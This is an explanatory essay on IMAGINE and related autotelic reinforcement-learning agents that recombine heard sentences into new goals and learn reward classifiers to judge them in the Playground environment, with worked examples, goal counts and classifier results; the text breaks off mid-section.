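# How agents recombine language into new goals, and whether those goals mean what people mean

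## Agents that turn descriptions into goals of their own

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, goal) is a learning program that generates and pursues its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. Some of these agents hold their goals as sentences. They act, receive a description of what they have just done, and keep that description as a goal to pursue later. A few also recombine words from the descriptions into sentences nobody has given them, and then practise those. IMAGINE, built in 2020, was an early example. Nobody has given such an agent a way to tell when it has fulfilled a sentence it made up, so it has to use its own standard, which may not match the one a person would use.

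### Goals as an input

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, and learning means adjusting the policy to raise the total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. In the standard version, an engineer writes a single reward function and the agent learns to do one thing, such as play chess.

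In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy π(s, g) chooses an action based on both the state s and the goal g, and the reward also depends on g. One network can then pursue many goals, and practice at one can help with another. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact code for the goal and R is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it. When the goal is a sentence, z is a list of numbers computed from the words, and R is a yes-or-no test of whether the situation satisfies the sentence.

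Under this definition, a goal's meaning depends on both R, which determines what the world looks like once the agent has succeeded, and the policy, which determines how the agent tries to achieve that. An agent can have either one right and the other wrong.

Because the goal is only an input, the agent can also change it after the fact. Suppose a robot tries to grasp a cup but knocks over a vase instead. It can relabel the episode as a successful example of knocking over a vase and learn from that. Researchers call this hindsight learning. It lets an agent learn from nearly every episode, provided that someone or something can judge which goals the episode achieved.

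Engineers usually choose the set of goals and write the tests for reaching them. Colas and colleagues use the word "autotelic" generously, for any agent that selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied the goals and the rewards. In more ambitious designs, such as IMAGINE, the agent also learns which goals exist and how to tell when it has reached one.

### Descriptions and instructions

Most agents that work with language follow instructions. A person says "grasp the red door", and the agent receives a reward if it succeeds. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that picks its own goals and receives no orders or outside reward. After it acts, a social partner (a person or a program standing in for one) describes what it has just done, for example "you grasp red door". The agent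 turns this description into a goal just by deleting "you", and adds "grasp red door" to its goals.

Colas and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement. Parents rarely teach by giving a command and then a reward, but they describe things to small children all the time. And someone who doesn't know what an agent might be capable of can hardly list every instruction in advance, but can easily comment on what has happened.

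The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration* (2020) and published the referees' reports on it. One referee asked for a real case in which a person is available to label what an agent achieved but not to say whether it met its goal. I think this objection is hard to answer for described goals.

A partner that gives every true description in effect tells the agent whether it succeeded, because a missing description means failure. Description differs from instruction when the goal is a sentence the partner never says. The agent composes such an imagined goal itself, so it has no example of a situation in which the goal was met, whereas a described goal comes with at least one.

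### Why earlier agents stayed close to past experience

Agents that invented their own goals existed before IMAGINE, but those goals were mostly images or positions. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) describes one such agent, called RIG. It first moves at random and collects camera images. These are used to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short vector and learns to rebuild the image from it. To set itself a goal, the agent draws a new vector from the region that the training images occupy. It then tries to reach a scene with a similar vector. Its reward is −‖e(s) − e(g)‖, the negative distance between the vector for the current camera image and the vector for the goal. Nobody has to choose goals or write a task-specific reward, and the method worked on a real robot arm.

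A model of past images produces more images like them. In the survey's terms, such an agent samples only within the convex hull of the goals it has already met, meaning between them. A robot that has only pushed a block around a table will not picture the block on a shelf. Goals that stay close to experience can also be infeasible. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) points out that RIG's sampling assumes the agent can reach every encoded state from any starting point, which may be false, so some of its goals are physically implausible.

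Goal images also specify too much. An agent in a scene with three red cats cannot match a goal image of dogs and lions. "Grow any plant" requires only that at least one plant get bigger, regardless of everything else in the scene. Sentences are useful as goals because they can leave details open, but an agent must first work out what a sentence requires, whereas RIG can measure its distance from a goal image without interpreting anything.

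Colas and colleagues describe recombined sentences as "out-of-distribution" goals, meaning beyond the range of known effects. Another NeurIPS referee found the term loose. Any new sentence is out of distribution relative to a list of past goals, but new combinations of old parts might be in distribution under a good model of the language. The referee suspected that the authors meant generalization.

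### Vygotsky on children who talk to themselves

The idea of using language to get beyond past experience came from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget had found that nearly half of what children say in their seventh year is egocentric speech, which is addressed to nobody, and he thought it served no purpose and disappeared as children grew up. The Soviet psychologist Vygotsky reports experiments in *Thinking and Speaking* that suggested otherwise. When he and his collaborators let children draw but arranged for the paper or the right pencil to be missing, egocentric speech almost doubled. One boy of five and a half broke his pencil while drawing a streetcar, muttered "It's broken", then picked up watercolours and painted a streetcar broken in an accident.

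Vygotsky also saw that the talk came earlier in the action over time. At first it marked the end of an action or a turning point in it, then it moved towards the middle, and finally to the beginning, where it served as a plan. He compared this with how children name their drawings. The youngest draw first and then decide what they have drawn, while older children decide beforehand. The description thus turns into a goal, and IMAGINE copies this step. Vygotsky and Luria (1930), in *Tool and symbol in child development*, add that speech makes a child less dependent on what is in view. They argue that words let a child construct far more possibilities than an ape can realize through action.

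The psychology is less settled than its use in AI papers might suggest. Duncan and Pratt (1997), who studied how private speech changes as children practise a task, describe the later evidence as limited. One NeurIPS referee doubted that the effect of language on children's exploration could easily be separated from the effect of growing up. But the engineering argument can stand without the developmental one. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) argue that swapping words is easier than recombining raw sensations and movements. An agent that has never seen a plant grow would struggle to generate a convincing image of it, but could produce a sentence describing it by changing a single word in another sentence.

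### The Playground environment

To test this, Colas and colleagues built Playground, a flat, square world. The agent is a small disc, drawn as a hand, that can move around and open or close a gripper. Every scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten pieces of furniture, ten plants and two supplies, food and water. Each object has a size and a shade of red, blue or green. The language has five category words, "animal", "plant", "furniture", "supply" and "living thing", which covers animals and plants.

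The agent receives each object's type, position, colour and size directly, rather than pixels. It also receives how these have changed since the episode began, which it needs to detect growth. The data doesn't include categories such as "plant", so the agent can learn that a cactus is a plant only from how sentences use the word.

A simple grammar generates the descriptions, with three predicates:

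- "Go" takes one of nine zones, as in "go bottom left".
- "Grasp" takes a colour or "any", followed by an object type or a category, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any animal".
- "Grow" takes the same kind of phrase, but the achievable goals include only living things, as in "grow green animal".

"Grasp" and "grow" can also be followed by phrases such as "any blue thing". Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

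The grammar yields 256 achievable goals. The experimenters held back 64 of them for testing, including every goal that names a plant, or living things in general, as the thing to grow. The held-back sentences contain almost no new words (the exception is "flower"), so they mostly test new combinations of familiar ones.

In these experiments the social partner is a program. At the end of each episode it describes what happened, accurately and completely, except that it never uses a held-back sentence. At the start of each episode it receives the agent's goal and arranges the scene. If the goal names an object, the program puts a matching object in the scene. If the goal begins with "grow", it also adds a supply, which for a plant is water.

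The second role gives the agent a good deal of help. The partner will never tell the agent that a plant has grown, but when the agent composes "grow red cactus" for itself, a program that already has the correct reading of the sentence lays out a red cactus and some water. The agent doesn't have to find these objects, though it still has to discover what to do with them. A robot in a real house would not have this help unless a person provided it.

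Playground is deliberately small so that its makers could study imagined goals apart from the difficulties of vision and full natural language. The NeurIPS referees accepted this reasoning but noted that 256 goals is not many, that the language is natural only in a technical sense, and that the work makes strong assumptions about the partner's abilities. Success in Playground shows that the mechanism can work when words have regular meanings, which everyday words often lack.

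### Old words in new combinations

Language is compositional to the extent that the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and how they are combined. This is why people can understand sentences they have never heard before. Systematic generalization is a learner's ability to correctly interpret new combinations of words it has learned in other combinations.

In the standard example from Playground, the agent has learned "grow any animal" and "grasp any plant". If it generalizes systematically, it can also interpret "grow any plant", a sentence its partner never utters. It should look for a plant and count the goal as reached when a plant gets bigger.

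In the example, the designers deliberately made food help animals grow but do nothing for plants. An agent that carries over everything it knows about growing animals will sometimes bring food to a cactus and wait for it to grow. Colas and colleagues make the same point with feeding a cat and feeding a plant, which both involve bringing supplies but are not the same activity.

The agent that brings food to the cactus has not necessarily misunderstood the sentence. The intended meaning of a goal sentence is the set of conditions under which a competent speaker would say that someone had fulfilled it. For "grow any plant", the condition is that a plant has grown. If the agent sees no growth and scores its attempt as a failure, it has understood the goal but chosen a bad method, which practice can correct. It has the meaning wrong if it scores the attempt as a success, and more practice will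 then only make it better at bringing food.

### Meaning, feasibility and desirability

Discussions of imagined goals often conflate three separate questions: whether the agent interprets the new sentence as a speaker would, whether anyone can achieve the goal in the environment, and whether anyone would want it pursued.

Two goals in Playground show the difference between a goal that can't be achieved and one that has no clear meaning. On their project page, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) show the agent trying and failing to grow furniture, which they call a "crazy" goal. But any English speaker could say that "grow red lamp" would succeed if a red lamp got bigger, and that this won't happen. The same page shows the agent attempting to go "left-right", which they call meaningless. A speaker would not know what to check to decide whether the agent had succeeded. Both attempts fail, so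 a success rate alone cannot distinguish them.

The fact that a goal is achievable does not show that the agent understands the sentence describing it either. The agent may attach the wrong condition to the sentence, satisfy that condition every time and record each attempt as a success.

Whether a goal is desirable hardly matters in Playground, where growing a pig or grasping a sofa does no harm. Colas and colleagues even count watering furniture as a sign of willingness to try things, and compare it to a child feeding a doll. Desirability matters more outside a toy world. A household robot that has learned "water the fern" and "dust the laptop" could swap the nouns to get "water the laptop". The new goal is meaningful and easy to carry out, but nobody in the house would want it done.

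In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that chose its goals with no regard for human needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They draw on guided play, in which an adult lets a child choose what to do but steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. They want people to have similar influence over which goals an agent represents and which it selects. The partner in Playground has less influence. It can steer the agent by choosing which outcomes to mention, but it can't tell the agent that a goal is a bad idea.

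## How known sentences are recombined into new goals

IMAGINE composes new goals by swapping words in sentences it has heard. When two sentences differ by a single word, it treats the two differing words as interchangeable and swaps one for the other in other sentences. Colas and colleagues call this rule the construction grammar heuristic, after the theory of language that inspired it. The rule uses only text, not the scene or what the words refer to, so composing "grow green tree" doesn't tell the agent what would fulfil that goal.

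### The procedure

The agent begins with its described goals. From these it builds a list of templates, which are sentences it will later alter, and sets of words that it counts as equivalent. The steps are:

1. Take a described goal and compare it with each template stored so far.
2. If it differs from every template by two or more words, store it as a new template.
3. If it differs from a template by exactly one word, pair the two differing words. If neither word belongs to a set yet, start a new set with them. Otherwise, add both words to any set that already contains one of them.
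4. After going through all the described goals, return to the templates. In each one, replace one word at a time with every other member of that word's set.
5. Delete any result that is already a described goal. The remaining sentences are the imagined goals.

The agent runs the procedure again after each episode, since the social partner may have said something new. If the partner later uses a sentence the agent has already composed, that sentence becomes a described goal.

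Step 3 can make two words equivalent even if no pair of described goals uses them in the same frame. Suppose the agent has heard "grow red lion" and "grow red animal", which pair "lion" with "animal". It then hears "grasp blue lion" and "grasp blue lamp", which pair "lion" with "lamp", so all three words are now in one set. The partner never says "grasp blue animal", because the experimenters held that sentence back, and never says that a lamp has grown. "Animal" and "lamp" are therefore equivalent only because each shares a different frame with "lion". The agent can now compose "grasp blue animal", which it can achieve, and "grow red lamp", which it can't.

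### Six sentences worked by hand

A short run shows the procedure producing a good goal, an impossible one and a malformed one. Suppose the agent hears these six descriptions in this order:

| Described goal | Comparison with the templates | What the agent stores |
|---|---|---|
| grow red lion | no templates yet | a template |
| grasp red lion | one word from "grow red lion" | "grow" and "grasp" are equivalent |
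| grasp green tree | two or more words from every template | a template |
| grasp red lamp | two or more words from every template | a template |
| grasp any lamp | one word from "grasp red lamp" | "red" and "any" are equivalent |
| grasp any blue thing | two or more words from every template | a template |

The agent now has four templates and two pairs of equivalent words. Swapping one word at a time produces seven sentences, two of which it has already heard. The other five are "grow any lion", "grow any blue thing", "grow green tree", "grow red lamp" and "grasp red blue thing".

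The partner would eventually have used the first two sentences. "Grow green tree" is the kind of goal the designers hoped for, because the partner never says it and the agent can achieve it with water. "Grow red lamp" follows the grammar, but furniture never grows in Playground. "Grasp red blue thing" breaks the grammar.

The order of the sentences matters because the agent compares each new sentence only with the templates. If the first two descriptions had been swapped, "grasp red lion" would have been the first template. "Grasp red lamp" differs from it by one word, so the agent would have paired "lion" with "lamp" and never paired "red" with "any". It would still have composed "grow green tree", but its impossible goal would have been "grow any lamp", and it would have composed nothing malformed. In the experiments, the agent heard all 192 described goals early in training, so their order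 probably had little effect.

Both errors arise because the agent learns an equivalence in one context and applies it in every context. "Red" and "any" are interchangeable before "lamp", but replacing "any" with "red" in "any blue thing" produces "red blue thing", which has two colours. A slightly better grammar would fix this by keeping colours separate from "any".

"Grow red lamp" is harder to prevent, because it comes from the same swap that produced "grow green tree". The evidence for that swap was a lion, which the agent had both grasped and grown. The six sentences mention the tree and the lamp only as things to grasp, so they give no reason to expect that one can grow and the other can't. A cautious rule could allow "grow" only with nouns the agent had already heard after "grow". That would rule out the lamp, but also the tree, and the agent would never try to grow a plant. A useful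 rule has to go beyond what the agent has heard, and will sometimes produce goals that are wrong.

### The goals IMAGINE composed

Starting from all the described goals, Colas and colleagues obtained 136 new sentences. Their published list divides as follows:

| Kind of sentence | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back test goals | 56 | grow green tree |
| Growing furniture or supplies | 56 | grow red lamp |
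| Going to a zone the grammar doesn't name | 12 | go left bottom |
| Malformed | 12 | grasp red blue thing |

Colas and colleagues count the second and third kinds together, as 68 sentences that are well formed but unachievable.

The heuristic's coverage, the share of held-back test goals that the agent composes, is 56 out of 64, or 87.5%. Its precision is the share of imagined goals that the agent can achieve in the environment. The paper reports this as 45%, but its own counts give 56 out of 136, or 41%. The published figure may leave out the 12 malformed sentences, since 56 out of 124 is 45%.

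These scores are far better than chance. When the experimenters strung together random words from the described goals, coverage and precision were both close to zero. But Playground's language suits the heuristic unusually well. Its grammar consists of a few short patterns with slots, and the experimenters made the test set by removing some of the ways to fill those slots. Each of the 56 test goals made of familiar words is a single swap away from a described goal, and the heuristic finds them all.

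The eight goals it misses all contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses because the experimenters held back every sentence containing it. The agent still encounters flowers, and when it picks up a red one, it can hear "you grasp any red thing" or "you grasp red plant". But it can't produce "flower" by rearranging words it already knows. For comparison, Colas and colleagues also tested an ideal composer with perfect coverage and precision, and they had to add the eight flower goals to its list themselves.

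The precision figure also depends on whose interpretation counts. The paper classes "go left bottom" as unachievable, but a person would go to the bottom left corner, and the agent can go there too. The only obstacle is that the program standing in for the partner has no test for this word order, because the grammar names the zone "bottom left". Three more sentences reverse the name of a corner. The remaining eight combine "center" with a side, as in "go top center", which most people would take to mean the middle of the top edge. If all 12 count as achievable, precision rises to exactly 50%.

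A competent speaker could say what would fulfil at least 124 of the 136 sentences, or 91%, including the 56 about growing furniture and supplies. Some of the malformed sentences are borderline. "Grasp red blue thing" might refer to a red and blue striped ball in an ordinary playroom, although every object in Playground has a single colour. "Go left right" is harder to interpret. The heuristic is thus much better at composing sentences that mean something to a person than goals that the agent can reach.

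The list doesn't quite match the printed procedure. It includes "go left bottom", which is two swaps away from any described goal, although the procedure makes only one swap at a time. It also lacks repetitions such as "grasp blue blue thing", which the procedure should generate. The program that produced the list presumably differed slightly from the published pseudocode. This doesn't affect the counts, but someone who rebuilt the heuristic from the paper might get a different set of goals.

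### How new the goals are

As one NeurIPS referee of Colas and colleagues' paper objected, calling imagined goals "out-of-distribution" means little until someone defines the distribution. The heuristic that produces these goals is a crude model of past sentences, and all 136 new sentences are to be expected under that model.

The test goals are out-of-distribution in their wording, because they combine words in ways that no described goal does. But a new sentence can describe a familiar event. When the agent picks up a green dog, the partner already says "you grasp any dog" and "you grasp any green thing", so the test goal "grasp green dog" describes something the agent has done before and heard described in other words. The partner has never named a tree as the thing that grew, however, so the agent may have to change its behaviour to achieve "grow green tree". Calling both goals out-of-distribution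 obscures this difference, which matters for exploration because only the second goal is likely to lead the agent to do something new.

Colas, the first author of the IMAGINE paper, later wrote with Teodorescu and other colleagues in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) that IMAGINE could generate only "slight variations of training goals". They attribute this to the limited algorithm for composing goals, its lack of grounding, and the limited generalization of the reward function. Their paper introduces a successor that uses a language model to compose goals, so they had some reason to stress the older system's limits.

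The verdict is fair as a description of the sentences. An imagined goal has the same length and structure as a described one, with a word or two changed. The agent can't join two goals, as in "grow the lion and then go left", or compose a goal of putting one object beside another. But a small change in wording can require a large change in behaviour. Of the 56 test goals that the agent composes, 40 involve growing a plant, and the agent will fail at these if it brings food to the plant, as it might for an animal. Others, such as "grasp blue door", require almost no new skills.

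The complaint about grounding is also fair, because the heuristic doesn't use all the information in the descriptions. When the agent picks up a green tree, the partner says "you grasp green tree" and also "you grasp any living thing". The partner says the second sentence when the agent picks up a lion too, but never when it picks up a lamp. An agent that tracked which sentences describe the same event would have some reason to expect a tree to grow as a lion does, and less reason to expect it of a lamp. The heuristic treats trees and lamps alike because it compares only the spelling of sentences.

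### What the heuristic takes from construction grammar

Construction grammar is a family of theories in which knowing a language means knowing many constructions. *Constructions* (Goldberg, 2003) defines these as stored pairings of form and function. They range from single words and idioms to general patterns such as the passive. Some are partly filled, like "jog someone's memory", which has a slot for the person. On this view, people learn constructions from the language they hear, using general mental abilities rather than an inborn grammar.

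Colas and colleagues draw especially on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how children learn such patterns. A child hears and imitates sentences of the form "Draw X", "Draw X on Y" and "Draw X for Y". Over time the child works out which words can fill the same slot, and swaps them to say new things. IMAGINE does something similar when it pairs "lion" with "lamp".

The resemblance is weaker for verbs. Tomasello found that children use a newly learned noun freely in new sentences before they are two, but until about the age of three, they mostly use a new verb only in the patterns in which they have heard it. IMAGINE swaps "grasp" for "grow" as readily as one noun for another. A child who followed Tomasello's pattern would be unlikely to form "grow green tree" by changing the verb in "grasp green tree", but might form it by changing the noun in "grow green lion".

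Researchers disagree about how much children's early speech depends on particular words. *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition* (2002), a reply to Tomasello, accepts that children learn facts specific to individual verbs, but argues that more abstract knowledge also plays a part early on. The dispute matters less for IMAGINE than for psychology, since a program can swap words usefully whether or not children do.

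A more serious difference is that the heuristic uses the forms of constructions but ignores their functions. In Goldberg's account, speakers can combine constructions freely only if the constructions don't conflict, and many conflicts concern meaning. "Liza sent Stan a book" is fine, but "Liza sent storage a book" is not, because this pattern implies giving and so needs a recipient who can receive something. A program that only swapped words could treat "Stan" and "storage" as interchangeable after reading "Liza sent a book to Stan" and "Liza sent a book to storage", and then produce the bad sentence. IMAGINE composes "grow red lamp" in the same way, and its heuristic cannot represent which things can grow.

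### The same method as data augmentation

Researchers in language processing had already used a similar method to create extra training examples. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) proposed a rule called GECA. If two fragments of text occur in the same surroundings at least once, either can replace the other wherever it occurs. The fragments can be longer than a word and can have gaps. For example, given "She picks the wug up" and "She puts the wug down" (a "wug" is an invented thing), "picks … up" and "puts … down" are interchangeable under the rule.

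Andreas calls this principle "obviously wrong" as a claim about language. English has nouns such as "record" that are spelled like verbs, and under the principle, these would count as evidence that nouns and verbs in general are interchangeable. He defends using it on practical grounds, since the invented examples help if their errors do less harm than a shortage of data would.

Invented examples helped a great deal on SCAN, a set of simple English commands, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. Andreas trained a neural network on data in which "jump" appeared only as a command by itself, and the network failed on every longer test command containing "jump". With 395 invented examples added to the original 12,620, it got 87% right. Only three examples, the bare commands "run", "walk" and "look", showed that "jump" could behave like other verbs. Without them, Andreas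 notes, the rule that invented the examples would have generated no new uses of "jump" and accuracy would have fallen back to zero. IMAGINE has the same problem with "flower", for which it has no evidence at all.

Andreas also checked samples of the invented sentences by hand. In 100 examples based on questions about United States geography, 96% were grammatical and 98% had the right meaning. In 100 sentences based on English Wikipedia, 79% were grammatical but only 51% made acceptable sense. One of them placed a basalt monument "in the night sky". The geography questions cover a narrow subject, and Andreas required all the surrounding text to match, while for Wikipedia he required only the two nearest words on either side to match. IMAGINE resembles the geography case in both respects, since its sentences are short and uniform and everything but one word has to match.

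Colas and colleagues cite Andreas's results as a reason to think their heuristic could scale to more realistic language. The Wikipedia figures are a reason for more caution. People also rarely describe events in sentences that differ by exactly one word, so an agent that needed such pairs would find fewer of them in ordinary speech. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of their paper asked for a task with a richer grammar, which would have tested this directly.

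Later methods use more of a sentence's structure. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) lists several, including one that replaces whole branches of a sentence's parse tree, one that first infers a grammar from the training data, and one that learns how to recombine examples instead of following a fixed rule. A method that uses phrase boundaries could avoid "grasp red blue thing", but avoiding "grow red lamp" would also require information about lamps.

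Andreas's task also differs from IMAGINE's because each sentence in SCAN and in the geography questions comes with its meaning, written as a sequence of actions or a database query. GECA changes both together. When it replaces "walk" with "jump" in a command, it also replaces the walking action with the jumping action, so the new command comes with an answer. That answer is usually right, and Andreas argues that the occasional bad example may do no harm if it is unlike any input the network later receives.

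IMAGINE recombines only sentences. When it changes "grasp green tree" to "grow green tree", it has no matching example of what a grown tree looks like, so it has to get the new sentence's meaning from its learned reward function. If the new sentence is a bad one, the agent wastes practice time on it.

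## How the agent judges whether an imagined goal has been met

When the IMAGINE agent composes the goal "grow any plant", nobody tells it whether it has grown one. It relies on its learned reward function, a classifier that it trains on described goals and then applies to imagined ones. To the agent, the sentence means whatever situations the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepted any scene in which the agent was holding a plant, the agent would learn to pick up plants, and it would never learn from later experience that English speakers mean something else.

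The classifier can output only yes or no, so it gives every sentence a meaning and can't reject nonsense such as "go left right".

Agents learned what counts as success separately from how to achieve it before IMAGINE. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model to recognize when an agent had carried out an instruction, while a policy learned how to do it. They then changed the physics of their grid world so that red squares could no longer move. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of them were still possible. Training the policy further with the reward model frozen raised success to 69.3%. The instructions still meant the same thing, so the agent could still use the old reward model to learn new methods. IMAGINE needs something similar for "grow any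 plant", because plants and animals both get bigger when they grow but need different supplies.

### From a sentence to a yes or no

Colas and colleagues built the reward function to look at one object at a time. It works as follows:

1. The language encoder, a small recurrent network, reads the goal word by word and turns it into a list of 100 numbers. It learns together with the rest of the reward function.
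2. A further layer turns those numbers into an attention vector, which holds one weight between 0 and 1 for each feature the agent can observe about an object and its own body.
3. For each object, the agent lists these features, which include whether it is holding the object and what has changed since the episode began. It multiplies each feature by its weight, so a weight near 0 hides the feature.
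4. A scoring network turns the weighted list into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates whether this object fulfils the goal. The same network scores every object.
5. If any object scores above 0.5, the answer is yes.

As a formula:

R(s, g) = OR[ f(s₁ ⊙ α), f(s₂ ⊙ α), …, f(s_N ⊙ α) ]

Here s is the situation, g is the encoded goal, sᵢ is the feature list for object i, α is the attention vector computed from g, ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and f is the scoring network. OR is a small network that the researchers trained beforehand to imitate the logical operation, so that corrections could flow back through it to the encoder. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper by the same team (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), states that "if any object verifies the goal, then the whole scene verifies it."

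Suppose the goal is "grow any plant", the scene contains a cactus, a lamp and some water, and the agent has just watered the cactus. When Colas and colleagues inspected a trained agent, they found that attention worked backwards from what one might expect. If a sentence named a type or category of object, the weights for those types were close to 0 and the weights for all the other types were close to 1. A plant would therefore show up as an object with no type signal left. For "grow" goals, the weights also picked out the change in size. With illustrative numbers, the calculation looks like this:

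| Object | Type signal after weighting | Change in size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | 0 | +0.05 | 0.9 |
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Water | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

The cactus scores above 0.5, so the answer is yes. If the agent had brought food instead, the cactus would have stayed the same size, no object would have passed, and the answer would have been no. A lion that grew would also fail, because its type signal would be 1. Poorly learned weights can cause mistakes. If the encoder had not quite learned that a bonsai is a plant, the bonsai's type signal might be 0.6, and the agent could grow a bonsai without getting credit.

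The design also makes it harder for the network to confuse growing a thing with feeding it than if it saw the whole scene at once. When the network scores the cactus, it has no information about the food or water, so it can't learn to judge growth by whether a supply has reached the plant. It has to rely on the features of the cactus and the agent's body, and the change in size is the obvious one to use.

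Because the function scores each object separately, it can't represent relations between objects, so it could not judge "grasp the thing to the left of the dog". Karch and colleagues addressed this by scoring pairs of objects, which means three scores for a scene of three objects and six for a scene of four. The function also can't judge a goal such as "go left slowly", because it compares only the present with the start of the episode and receives no information about what happened in between.

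### Learning from what the partner leaves unsaid

The training examples come from the partner's descriptions. Suppose an episode ends with the agent holding a red cat. The partner says "you grasp red cat", "you grasp any cat", "you grasp any red thing" and whatever else is true. The agent stores each of these goals with the final scene and the label "yes". It stores every other goal it has heard before, such as "grasp red lamp" or "grow red cat", with the same scene and the label "no". Once the agent has heard all 192 described goals, each episode yields a few positives and many negatives, so the training program adjusts the mix until a fifth of the examples for each sentence are positive.

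The agent treats the partner's silence as a "no" only for goals the partner has used at some point. The partner never says "grow green tree", even when a green tree has grown. If the agent treated that silence as a "no", it would learn that nothing could ever fulfil the goal. Imagined goals therefore have no "yes" or "no" examples, and the classifier's interpretation of them depends entirely on what it learned from other sentences.

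Some of those sentences may give the agent indirect evidence about growing plants. "Grow any red thing" is not among the held-back goals, so under the published rules the partner should say it when a red cactus grows. The agent would then have evidence that a growing cactus counts as growing something, even though no sentence would have paired "grow" with "plant" or the name of a plant.

The agent can safely treat unmentioned descriptions as false only if its partner mentions every description that applies, as the program in Playground does by default. A person who sees the agent pick up a red cat might say only "you grasp red cat". The agent would then store "grasp any cat" as a failure, a false negative. If the person always left out the general description, the classifier could learn that grasping a red cat doesn't count as "grasp any cat".

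People systematically leave out some true descriptions. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, compared the captions people wrote for photographs with lists of the objects in them. The most neglected kind of object appeared in captions only about half as often as in the photographs. People also tend not to call bananas yellow, because bananas usually are yellow. A classifier trained directly on such captions learns to predict what people would mention rather than what is there. An agent trained in the same way might pick up a banana and conclude that it had failed to "grasp any yellow thing".

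A list of descriptions can leave out a great many true sentences. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) rechecked part of a well-known dataset that pairs each caption with a single photograph. With the help of human judges, they found 8.5 times as many true matches from captions to photographs as the dataset recorded, and 3.6 times as many from photographs to captions. These figures overstate what an attentive partner would miss, because the people who wrote the captions had never looked at the other photographs.

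IMAGINE has no model of its partner, as Sigaud and colleagues note in their checklist of what teachable agents need, so it can't guess why a speaker left something out, as a human listener often can. Other researchers have tried to correct for missing positives statistically. Bahdanau and colleagues faced a version of the problem because they labelled everything their agent did as a failure, which became less accurate as the agent improved. They ranked these supposed failures by the reward model's score and discarded the top 75%, assuming the real successes would be among them. When they discarded fewer, training started faster but later deteriorated.

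Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that such experience should be treated as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Their method assumes the share of successes is known and uses it to correct the training. The correction also assumes that the labelled successes are typical of all successes. That would be true of a partner who forgets things at random, but less true of the bananas, because the yellow things people bother to call yellow are not typical yellow things. Misra and colleagues instead train one classifier for whether something is present and another for whether people would mention it.

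A classifier can still work with some noise of this kind. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) trained a similar classifier on crowd workers' descriptions of robot recordings. For each description, they used recordings with a different description as negatives, even though two descriptions can be true of the same action. They accepted the resulting false negatives, and the classifier still worked well enough for a real robot arm to carry out tasks such as opening a drawer.

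Colas and colleagues also tested a partner who gave less feedback, naming one goal the agent had reached and one it had not. This gave the agent an explicit negative example to learn from, so the experiment did not test what happens when a partner's silence misleads the agent.

### Five kinds of new sentence

The 64 held-back goals test whether the classifier can generalize in five ways. The table shows how the goals divide among these, with the results Colas and colleagues report after 25,000 episodes.

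| What is new | Example | Number of goals | Reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute with object | grasp red tree | 4 | Good |
| Unknown object word | grasp red flower | 8 | Poor |
| Predicate with category | grasp any animal | 4 | Good |
| Predicate with object | grasp any fly | 4 | Good |
| Predicate with changed dynamics | grow any plant | 44 | Good |

Four of the five require the classifier to combine words it has learned from other goals. For "grasp any fly", it has learned about flies from goals such as "grow any fly" and about grasping from goals that name other objects. "Grow any plant" is meant to be the hardest combination because food no longer works, but this is a difficulty for the policy. The classifier only has to detect that something has become bigger, which looks the same in a cactus as in a lion.

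The goals with "flower" are a different case because the word never occurs in training. The encoder has separate weights for each word, and training changes only the weights for words that occur. The weights for "flower" therefore keep their random initial values, and the word adds noise to the encoding of the whole sentence. A person might work out the meaning by elimination, reasoning that everything else in the room has a name and so the unfamiliar word must belong to the flower, but nothing in IMAGINE does this. The failure matters little for imagined goals, since none of them contains "flower".

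Karch and colleagues report slightly less favourable results, in which the reward function seemed to generalize less well than the policy, especially when an attribute or a predicate was combined with a new object. Both papers warn that these scores may not reflect how well the classifier performs during normal training, because the test episodes came from a different agent.

### How often the classifier was right

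For a cleaner test, Colas and colleagues took the reward function out of the agent and trained it on a fixed set of 50,000 recorded episodes. They compared the object-by-object design with a flat one that takes in the whole scene at once. The flat design has to learn separately what a red cat looks like in each position on its list of objects. These were the results in 2020, as averages with standard deviations:

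| Design | F1 on described goals | F1 on test goals |
|---|---|---|
| Object by object | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
| Flat | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that ignores correct "no" answers. This is useful here because most goals are unfulfilled most of the time, and a classifier that always said no would look accurate. The formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

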